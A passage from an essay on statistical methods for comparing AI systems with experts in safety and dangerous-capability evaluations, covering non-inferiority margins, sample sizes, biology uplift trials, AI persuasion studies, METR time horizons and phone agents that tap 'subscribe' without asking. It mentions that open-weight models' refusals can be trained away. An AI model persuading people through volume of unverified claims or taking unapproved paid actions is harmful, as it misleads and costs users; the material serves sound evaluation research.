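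Other remedies have been less successful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reviews an attempt to reduce the effect in seven ways, including slowing people's responses and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of common targets with feedback improved detection of rare ones, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with extra targets inserted was no more sensitive than screening by two people.

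Planted cases are still useful for measuring the problem. An evaluator could follow Evans and colleagues by slipping outputs of known status into the reviewers' ordinary queue, slowly enough that unsafe ones remain rare, and counting how many of the unsafe ones the reviewers catch. Giving the same outputs to the automated grader would compare it with the reviewers at the prevalence both will face in use, without waiting for thousands of real conversations to produce a single failure.

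## How many cases it takes to show that an AI is no worse than experts

Even with perfect grading, a test with too few cases can't show that a system is as safe as experts. In an invented example, a model gives unsafe advice on 3 of 20 cases and the experts on 1 of 20. The model fails three times as often, but a standard significance test gives p ≈ 0.6, so the evaluator can truthfully report "no significant difference". Chance could easily produce such a gap between two equally safe advisers, but that isn't evidence that the model and the experts are equally safe. Smaller tests are also more likely to produce this result. The chain's sixth premise therefore requires enough cases to rule out a shortfall larger than the non-inferiority margin.

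### Testing for "no worse"

An ordinary significance test assumes that there is no difference until the data show one. A non-inferiority test assumes that the new option is worse by at least the margin until the data show otherwise. If $p_m$ and $p_e$ are the true rates of unsafe outputs for the model and the experts, and $\Delta$ is the margin, the two hypotheses are

$$H_0: p_m - p_e \geq \Delta \qquad H_1: p_m - p_e < \Delta$$

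To test this, the evaluator calculates a 95% confidence interval for $p_m - p_e$ and checks whether the whole interval lies below $\Delta$. A small study has a wide interval, so it usually fails the test instead of passing by default. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a draft meant to replace older guidance, describes this method for medicines. It also covers "non-inferior safety", where a drug must not raise the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount.

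A system can be significantly worse than experts and still pass a non-inferiority test. Suppose a model gives unsafe advice on 2.3% of 100,000 cases and experts do so on 2.0% of another 100,000. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.17 to 0.43 percentage points. The model is clearly worse, but it passes if the test allows a margin of one percentage point.

*SafeMed-R1* (2026) makes the more common mistake of treating a non-significant difference as evidence of no difference. An expert panel rated answers to 30 questions about medication safety from a medical model and from junior doctors. Correctness averaged 4.73 out of 5 for the model and 4.53 for the doctors (p = 0.23), and the paper concludes that the model was better on safety "without sacrificing correctness". The p-value can't support the claim about correctness, but the averages might. A rough interval for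 the difference, ignoring that both sides answered the same questions, runs from 0.18 points below the doctors to 0.58 above. The model would therefore have counted as no worse than the doctors if the test had allowed it to score up to 0.2 points lower.

However, the median correctness rating was 5 out of 5 for both, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The European Medicines Agency warns that an insensitive study makes two treatments look more alike than they are. In an ordinary trial this makes it harder for the sponsor to show a benefit, but in a non-inferiority trial it can help a worse treatment pass. Easy cases, vague rubrics and tired graders can help a worse AI system pass in the same way.

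### Who should set the margin

The margin is a judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable, so it can't be calculated. In draft guidance, the European Medicines Agency wants researchers to set the margin before the study and, for safety questions, to justify it by the increase in risk that would be acceptable. It recommends consulting experts in the field or patient representatives. If no feasible study could rule out a difference that matters, the agency tells researchers to say so instead of choosing a margin they can meet.

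The people an AI system's errors would harm should have a say in the margin, along with whoever is responsible for them, such as a hospital or a regulator. Experts can explain what an error would do to a patient, but that doesn't make them the right people to decide how many extra errors patients should accept. The developer shouldn't set the margin alone, because a wide margin makes its product easier to approve.

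Medical trials often don't justify their margins. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a review of trials published in 2014 and 2019, found that the share explaining the size of their margin rose from 36.7% to 56.8%, and the share citing patients' values rose from 0.3% to 20.7%. Where trials reported absolute differences, the average margin was 11 in 2014 and 10 in 2019, presumably in percentage points. A margin that wide would be useless for rare harms. If experts give unsafe advice 2% of the time, a model could give it almost 12% of the time and still count as no worse.

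Guidance differs on whether a new option's advantages can justify a wider margin. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* suggests asking how much worse the new option could acceptably be, given its advantages. The European Medicines Agency doesn't let researchers widen the margin for assumed advantages, and prefers to weigh advantages after the trial has demonstrated them. The agency's approach is better for safety claims, because otherwise an AI could be called "no worse than experts" when it is worse but has an advantage such as lower cost. Advantages still matter, since a chatbot that answers at night may help more people than a slightly safer doctor whom nobody can reach.

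### When the test finds nothing unsafe

Sometimes a system produces no unsafe outputs at all in a test. If its true rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent clean cases is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the rule of three, which Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not seen a particular adverse event in a sample of more than 30 patients. If 300 cases contain no unsafe output, the unsafe rate is probably below 1%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 such cases, and lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000. One unsafe output among 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

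The bound applies only to the kind of cases in the test, and only if the grader would have caught an unsafe output. It also doesn't compare the system with anyone. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned to enrol 1,250 patients, so finding no liver problems would have put the rate of such problems below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 patients to have liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. Experts also make mistakes, so an evaluator comparing a model with them has to measure both error rates.

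Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, object to relying on the upper bound alone. They argue that analysts should use what they already know about the likely rate, and that a cautious bound can mislead when used in later calculations. For example, a developer who multiplies a 1% bound by ten million conversations would estimate 100,000 unsafe replies, although the true number could be close to zero.

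Earlier models are one source of such knowledge. When OpenAI tried to forecast a new model's misbehaviour, it struggled to improve on the assumption that nothing had changed since the previous model. But a developer's prior expectations may be too optimistic, and the rule of three has the advantage of not using them. Publishing the rule-of-three bound next to the estimate that uses prior knowledge would let readers see how much of the reassurance comes from the test.

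### Two sample sizes

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models. For yes-or-no verdicts on two separate sets of independent cases, it becomes

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_m(1-p_m) + p_e(1-p_e)\,]}{d^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of cases on each side. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false conclusion to 5% in a two-sided test for a difference, or 2.5% in a one-sided test for non-inferiority. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, which means an 80% chance of reaching the right conclusion if the assumed rates are correct. In a test for a difference, $d$ is the gap between the two rates. In a non-inferiority test, it is the distance between the true difference and the margin.

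An evaluator needs about 2,300 cases per group to tell an unsafe rate of 1% from one of 2% ($7.85 \times (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01^2$). The evaluator needs about 3,100 per group to show that a model is less than one percentage point worse than experts when both have a true rate of 2% ($7.85 \times (0.0196 + 0.0196) / 0.01^2$).

| Aim | Experts' true rate | Model's true rate | Cases per side |
|---|---|---|---|
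| Show that the rates differ | 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| Show "no worse" within 1 point | 2% | 2% | 3,100 |
| Show "no worse" within 1 point | 2% | 1.5% | 1,200 |
| Show "no worse" within 1 point | 2% | 2.5% | 13,800 |
| Show "no worse" within half a point | 2% | 2% | 12,300 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases needed. That number also depends heavily on the model's true rate, which nobody knows in advance, so an evaluator can justify a much smaller study by assuming that the model is slightly safer than the experts.

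Most of the work falls to the experts, who would need about 775 hours to give 3,100 answers at 15 minutes per case. A model can easily answer many more cases, which reduces the number of answers needed from the experts, but even with unlimited answers from the model, the experts would still need to give about 1,540.

### Harmful answers in radiation oncology

*Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* (Dennstädt, Schmerder and colleagues, 2025) used far fewer cases. Radiation oncologists from ten European hospital departments wrote down questions that came up in their work. Three senior specialists and a medical version of Llama 3 answered 50 of them. The physician who had asked each question then judged whether each answer could be harmful, without being told whether it came from a specialist or the model.

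The physicians considered 8 of the model's 50 answers (16%) potentially harmful, and 19 of the experts' 150 (13%). The difference wasn't significant (p = 0.63), and the researchers conclude that the model answers such questions "similarly well" to experts. But a rough 95% interval for the difference, ignoring that everyone answered the same questions, runs from −8 to +15 percentage points, so the model could be much safer than the experts or could give potentially harmful answers more than twice as often.

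Someone would have to accept a margin of more than 15 points to conclude from this study that the model is no worse. With a margin of five points and a true rate of 13% for both the model and the experts, the evaluator would need about 710 answers from each. The study was also weak as a test for a difference. The model would have had to give harmful answers to roughly a third of the questions for the study to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

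Dennstädt and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and advise against using such models as general assistants in the clinic. Their data support this advice better than they support the claim that the models performed "similarly well."

### Answers that are not independent

The 150 expert answers also contain less information than answers from 150 different experts would, because they came from only three people. The three gave 4, 7 and 8 harmful answers, and the model gave 8, as many as the worst of them and twice as many as the best. If we treat the three as a sample of senior radiation oncologists, a rough 95% interval for the average specialist's rate runs from 2% to 23%. Giving the same three people another 500 questions would measure their own rates more precisely but add little information about other specialists' rates.

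The same problem arises when an evaluator runs a model several times on each case, or makes variants of a case by changing details such as the patient's age. If a model misreads a case once, it will probably misread it again. If each case has $m$ answers and $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, here meaning how alike the answers to one case are, then $n$ answers carry about as much information as

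$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent cases. Suppose an evaluator runs 30 cases ten times each and gets 300 clean answers. If $\rho$ is 0.5, those answers are worth about 55 independent cases, and the upper bound on the unsafe rate is about 5% instead of 1%. If the ten answers to a case are always the same, there are really only 30 cases and the bound is about 10%.

Miller measured this effect on MGSM, a mathematics test with 250 questions in ten languages. Treating all 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 percentage points. Allowing for the repetition gave 1.62, about what 700 independent questions would produce. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by estimating uncertainty from resamples of whole questions, with all their paraphrases. It also cites a finding that typical evaluations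 of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. With errors that size, the data provide only as much information as about a sixth to a third of the claimed number of independent cases.

Repeated runs are still useful. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates noise caused by a model's varying answers to the same question from noise caused by the choice of questions. Repetition reduces only the first kind, but it can also reveal that a model fails on a case one time in ten, which a single run would usually miss. The evaluator should average the runs for each case and use the number of cases as the sample size. Evaluators can't repeat cases with experts in the same way, because experts remember what they wrote the first time.

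### Giving both sides the same cases

Some dependence helps the evaluator. In a paired design, the model and the experts answer the same cases, and the analysis compares them case by case. If both find the same cases hard, much of the luck in choosing cases cancels out. Miller recommends this whenever two models answer the same questions. When the two sets of scores have equal variance, pairing reduces the variance of the difference by a share equal to their correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. (Miller's worked example puts the reduction at a third, but his formula gives a half.)

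Suppose the model and the experts each fail on 2% of cases in the non-inferiority test, and half of those failures are shared. Their results then differ on only 2% of cases, and a paired design needs about 1,600 cases instead of 3,100. If they share no more failures than chance would produce, pairing does not reduce the number of cases needed. Pairing also does not correct for an unrepresentative set of cases, since the model and the experts are tested on the same set. Readers can check the result only if the evaluator publishes how often the model and the experts failed on the same case.

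That last detail is missing from *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026). The study used two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, to write records of the senior physician's first ward round from the notes of 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. Three emergency physicians compared these with the original records and scored each for potential harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death). Eight of DeepSeek's records, five of GPT-5.1's and two of the physicians' scored 4 or more, which counted as high harm.

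Zhu and colleagues report that this difference is significant (χ² = 7.8, p = 0.02), but an ordinary chi-squared test on these counts gives χ² ≈ 3.7 (p ≈ 0.16). In their methods section, they mention only chi-squared and Fisher's exact tests, neither of which accounts for the three records for each patient.

Cochran's Q, a test for paired yes-or-no results, would suit the design better. On these counts, Q could range from 3.6, if no patient had more than one high-harm record, to 9.0, if the high-harm records overlapped as much as possible, and it must reach about 6.0 to be significant. The closest possible value to the reported 7.8 is 7.7, so the difference may well be significant, but the published figures don't establish that.

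The overlap matters just as much when comparing DeepSeek with the physicians alone. If both patients with a high-harm physician record also had a high-harm DeepSeek record, DeepSeek did worse on six patients and better on none, and p = 0.03. If neither did, DeepSeek did worse on eight patients and better on two, and p = 0.11.

However, a non-significant result wouldn't show that the models are no worse than the physicians. DeepSeek's high-harm rate was 2.3 points above the physicians', and a rough interval that ignores pairing runs from about zero to 4.7 points. The study therefore can't show that DeepSeek's rate is at most one point higher. The study's recommendation that a senior physician review every record is sensible whichever test it used.

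### Counting severe errors for more

High-harm records are so rare that counting only them leaves most of the data unused, while an average harm score uses all 768 records. If the published averages (0.82 for DeepSeek and 0.45 for the physicians) and their standard deviations are correct, about 80 records from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Detecting the difference in high-harm records would take about 540 from each group.

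Zhu and colleagues report no significant difference between the three groups' averages (F = 0.97, p = 0.38), but those averages and their standard deviations give an F of about 12.6, which would be highly significant. The individual scores are needed to tell which figures are wrong.

Averaging error scores lets a reduction in minor errors offset an increase in potentially fatal ones. In a hypothetical example, one system makes 100 errors with a score of 1 and two with a score of 7 in every 1,000 records, for a total of 114 points. Another makes 50 errors with a score of 1 and four with a score of 7 in the same number of records, for a total of 78. The second system looks safer, although it makes twice as many potentially fatal errors.

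Steeper weights, such as the 1, 8 and 24 in the NOHARM benchmark, reduce this problem. But they also make the total depend more on a few severe errors, which loses some of the precision that averaging was meant to provide. Choosing the weights, like choosing the margin, is a judgement about acceptable harm, and the evaluator should fix both before seeing the results. If the evaluator publishes the number of errors at each severity level, readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

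## Expert comparisons in tests of dangerous capabilities

Tests for dangerous capabilities assess whether an AI system could help someone build a biological weapon, break into a computer network or manipulate voters. Expert-level performance on these tests is a warning. An expert baseline in virology, for example, represents ability that normally takes years of training, and a model that reaches it might make that ability available to anyone. The chain's seventh premise therefore requires the test to measure something at which expert-level performance is reassuring.

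The reversal also changes which flaws in a test are dangerous. Giving doctors too little time in a test of medical advice makes the system look safer than it is, but giving biologists too little time in a test of weapons knowledge makes it look more dangerous. That error may delay a useful product, but it won't put a dangerous one on the market. The flaws to worry about here raise the experts' score or lower the system's, such as comparing a model without tools to the best specialists in the field.

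### What beating or trailing the experts implies

People tend to conclude that a model that beats experts gives real help to someone who wants to do harm, and that a model that falls short of them poses little risk. Researchers call the help that a model gives "uplift", which we can write as

$$U = P(\text{success} \mid \text{person with the model}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{same person without it})$$

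The experts' score appears in neither term, so both conclusions need further premises.

A model beating experts on a test implies a large $U$ only if the test covers an obstacle that actually stops people. Someone without the expertise must also be able to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and carry out the advice with their own hands. And the model must add something they couldn't get from a search engine or another model.

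A model's scoring below experts shows that its risk is low only if the test draws out the best the model can do, including after a user has bypassed its safeguards. Models would also have to be dangerous only at expert level or above, which is doubtful. A novice who gets half the help an expert could give may still get much further than before, and a trained biologist could benefit from a model that is worse than she is in her own field but better in neighbouring ones.

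### Half an hour with a virology question

The best-known comparison of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which covers troubleshooting of complex virology experiments. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that experts had 15 to 30 minutes to answer each question they hadn't seen before, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The experts scored 22.2%. The leading model at the time outperformed 94% of them, even in their own sub-areas.

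An expert score of 22.2% is low partly because the marking is strict. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. In a hypothetical example, a question has six statements and an expert judges each correctly 78% of the time. If her errors are independent, she gets the whole question right $0.78^6 \approx 23\%$ of the time. Under the same assumption, a model that judges each statement correctly 88% of the time gets 46%. The model scores twice as high as the expert, though it is only ten percentage points more accurate on each statement.

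Testing virologists in their own specialties removes the usual objection that the experts were working outside their field. The half-hour time limit is less realistic, since a virologist with a failed experiment can think about it for a week and ask colleagues. But if the worry is that a model could replace a knowledgeable adviser, half an hour of an expert's full attention is a reasonable comparison.

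Zhang and colleagues then directly measured how much language models helped people answer such questions. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered questions from this test and others, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. On the virology questions, they scored 27.7% with the models and 5.1% without. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3% with the models and 10.4% without, while experts scored 31.0%.

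The comparison between the two conditions is fairly strong evidence that models help novices answer such questions, though ten people is a small group. The evidence that assisted novices beat experts is weaker, because the novices had up to an hour and a half per question, at least three times as long as the experts. On a third test, of molecular biology, the experts scored higher despite the novices' extra time (32.5% to 25.3%). Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a model's own score can overstate how well an untrained user would do with its help.

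### Expert baselines in developers' reports

Developers and governments now report many comparisons of this sort, with different experts and different ways of summarising their scores.

| Test | Experts' score | Models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | about 33%, a median | 43% to 59% (2026) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | 48% to 61% (2026) |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions | 40%, an average | all above the experts (2025) |
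| Open-ended questions on laboratory protocols | 42%, a median | all below the experts (2025) |

The first two rows come from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares the company's new model, Beam, with other open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify). On the molecular biology test, Beam scored 48.5% and ranked eighth of 13, and even the lowest-scoring model beat the experts by ten percentage points. Since all 13 models beat the experts, the expert baseline no longer separates one current model from another. The models' lead is more impressive because each expert answered only questions matched to their own expertise, while the models answered all 200.

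Reflection AI nevertheless rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", its term for a model that doesn't materially change the threat compared with similar open-weight models. This reasoning is sound for a single release, because an attacker gains little from an eighth-best model when seven better ones can already be downloaded. But if every developer reasons this way, each new model is compared with those already released, and open-weight models as a group can far surpass the experts without any one of them being rated as a material change in the threat. Reflection AI also points out that the test covers answering questions, not planning or carrying out experiments.

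*Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a different model with the same expert score, and the model roughly matches it. The report gives the expert score as 33.0 ± 0.0. Experts' scores vary, so the zero presumably means that nobody calculated the uncertainty.

#### Where to set the bar

The last two rows of the table come from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). For the questions on protocols, 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience had a median score of 42%. The model card also gives a "consensus" baseline of 54%. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI describes 54% as the 80th percentile of the experts' accuracy. It is unclear from the two documents whether the 54% measures the experts' consensus answers or the score of a strong individual expert.

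The choice matters because a model that scored 50% would beat the median expert but fall short of the higher bar. A higher bar is cautious in a test of medical advice but permissive in a test of dangerous capabilities, because it lets a model become more capable before it counts as expert. For another test, OpenAI had 12 experts answer 52 questions and used their 80th percentile score as the threshold. That is roughly the third-best score, so replacing one or two of the experts could change the threshold noticeably.

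OpenAI's worst-case study also included long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Experts scored about 20%, and OpenAI's released models scored about 0% because they always refused to answer. The models' low score is good evidence that they refuse such questions, but it doesn't show what they know. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train the refusals away, so an evaluator has to test a version without them before concluding that the risk is low.

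#### Who counts as an expert

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in December 2025, puts the best models up to 60% above its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions, and up to 90% above experts at helping with failed experiments. The baselines are 48% for chemistry and 38% for biology, although the report also gives an average of 40% to 50% for people with biology PhDs. The biology figures may differ because UK AISI accepted both PhD holders and equivalent professionals, such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy, who may know less about laboratory work.

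*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity-related tasks for AI agents, acknowledges that researchers have no agreed definition of an expert. Its experts had a biology PhD and at least two years of programming experience. The benchmark frames every task as a coding problem, which suits the models, but a biologist would do some of the tasks by hand or with dedicated software. The experts therefore probably scored lower than they would have if they had worked in their normal way. In a test of dangerous capabilities, overstating the models' ability relative to experts is safer than understating it, but it makes "better than experts" less informative.

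### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory biology takes manual skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether models help with both, a randomized trial run in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together simulate how researchers produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, and they received goals but no instructions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

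The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with access to only the internet (6.6%).

Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test, but models that outperformed virologists on written tests did not produce a visible jump in what beginners could do in the lab. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. The models also often gave wrong sequences and materials for one of the tasks, errors that a novice would struggle to notice.

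The trial is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

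After seeing these results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that language models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also got at least as far as the others, and usually further, on most of the intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, though an analysis chosen after the fact deserves less trust than a planned one.

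As in a non-inferiority test, anyone who calls this result reassuring has to set a margin, the largest increase they would accept. The data rule out only increases above about 2.6 times, and many people would set a lower margin for a skill that could contribute to a pandemic.

The laboratory figure of 1.4 also looks small beside Zhang and colleagues' result for written and coding tasks, where novices' adjusted success rate rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, or roughly 3.4 times. Their headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds. The participants and tasks differed, so the gap between the two studies doesn't measure how much less models help in the laboratory, but it fits the idea that written tests overstate that help.

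Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports results that point the other way. In UK AISI's tests, non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus when they had AI as when they had only the internet. AISI's internal studies also found that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Writing a feasible protocol is only part of recovering a virus, so the fivefold figure doesn't contradict Hong and colleagues. The claim about laboratory tasks might, but it is hard to weigh against a randomized trial without success rates for a comparison group.

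The trial had no expert group either, so it can't show how far the novices were from professional performance. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, two obstacles a real attacker would face. The models may have looked less useful than they could be, because participants had only four hours of training in using them and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work for analysis.

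Most importantly, the models date from mid-2025. On the molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues report 49% for a model of that generation working alone, while the best open-weight model in Reflection AI's comparison scored 59%. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Their result is the best available evidence of how little a high test score guaranteed in 2025, but it can't establish an upper limit on how much newer models help more practised users.

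### Persuasion with real money

Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can observe the outcome directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people held text conversations with either an AI system or a human persuader, without being told which. The study measured how far people's views moved and how much money they gave away, without using an answer key or a panel of graders.

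The experts were 56 unusually skilled debaters. All had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the British policy issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a non-political topic. The AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

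In the final experiment, the experts were 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers. The 14.7p difference is quite precise (95% interval 11.3p to 18.1p), but the multiple isn't, because the canvassers' own effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

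The researchers also tested the AI under the experts' conditions, a test missing from the Kenyan comparison of clinicians and models. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from volume. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

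The full-speed result matters more in a study of danger, because a propagandist has no reason to slow the system down. The slowed-down comparison would be the fair one in a study of skill, and it is still useful for finding a defence, since it suggests that limits on message length or speed might reduce the effect.

This is stronger evidence of real influence than an exam score, but it covers a narrow situation. The participants were paid volunteers who spent about ten minutes discussing a £1 gift with a stranger, and the canvassers had to type, although much of their experience was presumably in speaking to people. The interface also stopped persuaders from pasting in prepared text, which a real campaigner could do. About four and a half months later, when participants got another £1 to share, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect of the earlier conversation. The AI's effect on political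 attitudes had also shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, although it was still larger than the human persuaders' effect. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would have a lasting effect.

### Human time as a baseline

Some evaluations use the time experts take instead of their scores. METR, an organisation that studies what AI agents can do on their own, reports a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours. The people METR times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.

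This measure has an advantage over a test score, because most readers have some idea of what a day's work is. But somebody has to find out how long each task takes, and long tasks are expensive to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the number expected to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the rest, whereas it had measured 6 of the 14 in the smaller set.

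A claim such as "completes tasks that take an expert a day" therefore depends mostly on estimates. Suppose, hypothetically, that estimators put a group of tasks at eight hours but professionals would finish them in five. A model that completes half of them has a horizon of about five hours, not eight. Errors partly cancel out if some estimates are too long and others too short, but adding more estimated tasks won't correct a bias the estimators share, such as forgetting how quickly a specialist recognises a familiar problem.

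METR's confidence intervals are already wide. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. METR calculates these intervals by resampling its tasks and the models' attempts at them, so they don't account for an error shared by most of the time estimates. Changing the tasks can also change the result substantially. In the January revision, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

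METR's original method measured task length by averaging only the times of people who succeeded, so a task listed at eight hours may be one that many professionals failed. A model with a 50% success rate on it could be doing better or worse than a typical professional.

The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* tries to deal with this by comparing models with people's actual success rates at each task length. METR has played down those rates because it gave people too little incentive to finish the long tasks. The post's result is extremely sensitive to that weakness. METR's human data apparently produce the horizon in the title of a related discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, which is more than 800,000 years. If well-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure drops to 35.9 minutes.

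Labels based on careers are even less precise. The UK government announced that in 2025 a model had for the first time completed an "expert level" cyber task, defined as one requiring up to ten years of experience. This label describes the experience a person might need, but not how many people with that experience would complete the task or how long they would take.

METR could check its estimates by timing professionals on a random sample of the 26 untimed tasks. If the estimates are right, timing three professionals on each task would take at least 624 hours for all 26, but about 192 hours for a sample of eight. The sample would show whether the estimates are consistently too long or too short, and METR could then correct the other estimates by the factor found in the sample. Until somebody does this, it would be more accurate to say that a model completes half of the tasks that METR thinks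 would take a professional a day.

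## Whether matching experts shows that a system is safe

The chain's eighth premise is that a system is safe enough for its intended use if a fair test, with enough cases and dependable grading, has shown that it is no worse than experts. This can be false if the test measures the wrong outcomes, or if people would not otherwise consult experts. The experts' own failure rate may also be too high to accept, or may become too high when a system fails at the same rate across millions of conversations.

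### Harmless because it can't act

A system can avoid causing harm because it makes good choices or because it can't do much. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, a study of AI agents that operate smartphones. They ran tasks on real phones and picked out 700 moments, across more than 130 apps, when the agent's next action could be safe or unsafe. In one example, a user wants to download a song, and the screen shows a subscription page. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap the subscribe button. An agent that taps somewhere irrelevant also spends no money, but only because it has failed to deal with the page.

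The results for four of the eight agents, on the 684 cases that software could score, show how much this matters.

| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Neither | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

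When AutoGLM did something relevant, it took the unsafe action a third of the time, compared with a seventh for Gemini. An evaluator who counted only unsafe actions would still rank AutoGLM just ahead of Gemini, because it took no unsafe action in 90.5% of cases. If AutoGLM got better at using phones without making better choices, its rate of unsafe actions could rise from about 10% to about 33%. This is only a rough projection, because the screens AutoGLM can already handle may not be typical.

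The researchers also tested several agents without screenshots on 200 of the cases. The average rate of unsafe actions fell by about two-thirds, from 13.0% to 4.1%, because the agents failed to do anything useful in 77.0% of cases, up from 35.3%. Measuring only unsafe actions would therefore make the agents look safer when they had become less able to do the tasks.

Some of the actions in the "neither" column may have been reasonable. For example, an agent might ask the user what to do when the correct action in the answer key is to press "cancel". Tang and colleagues found 98 cases like this among 2,390, and counting them as safe didn't change the ranking. They didn't check for every other kind of reasonable action, so the true safe rates may be somewhat higher, but this probably explains little of AutoGLM's 71.5%.

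The same confusion could make a system look better than experts. If a careful person subscribes by mistake 2% of the time, a system that can never find the button will score better than she does. To prevent this, evaluators should separately report safe actions, unsafe actions and failures to act, for both the system and the experts.

### Compared with what?

When an AI system fails to act, a user on a subscription page might only miss a song, but a patient with a blood clot could die. In the NOHARM benchmark, omissions made up more than 80% of the models' severe errors. Wu and colleagues also scored a hypothetical baseline that never recommends action. It had potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, compared with 2.9% to 24.6% for the models.

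Wu and colleagues use this result to argue that anyone who worries about harm from AI advice must also count the harm of leaving things as they are, especially where patients struggle to see a specialist. This is a good argument when the patient has no other help, because a rule that allowed only systems as good as specialists would not help a town that has no specialists.

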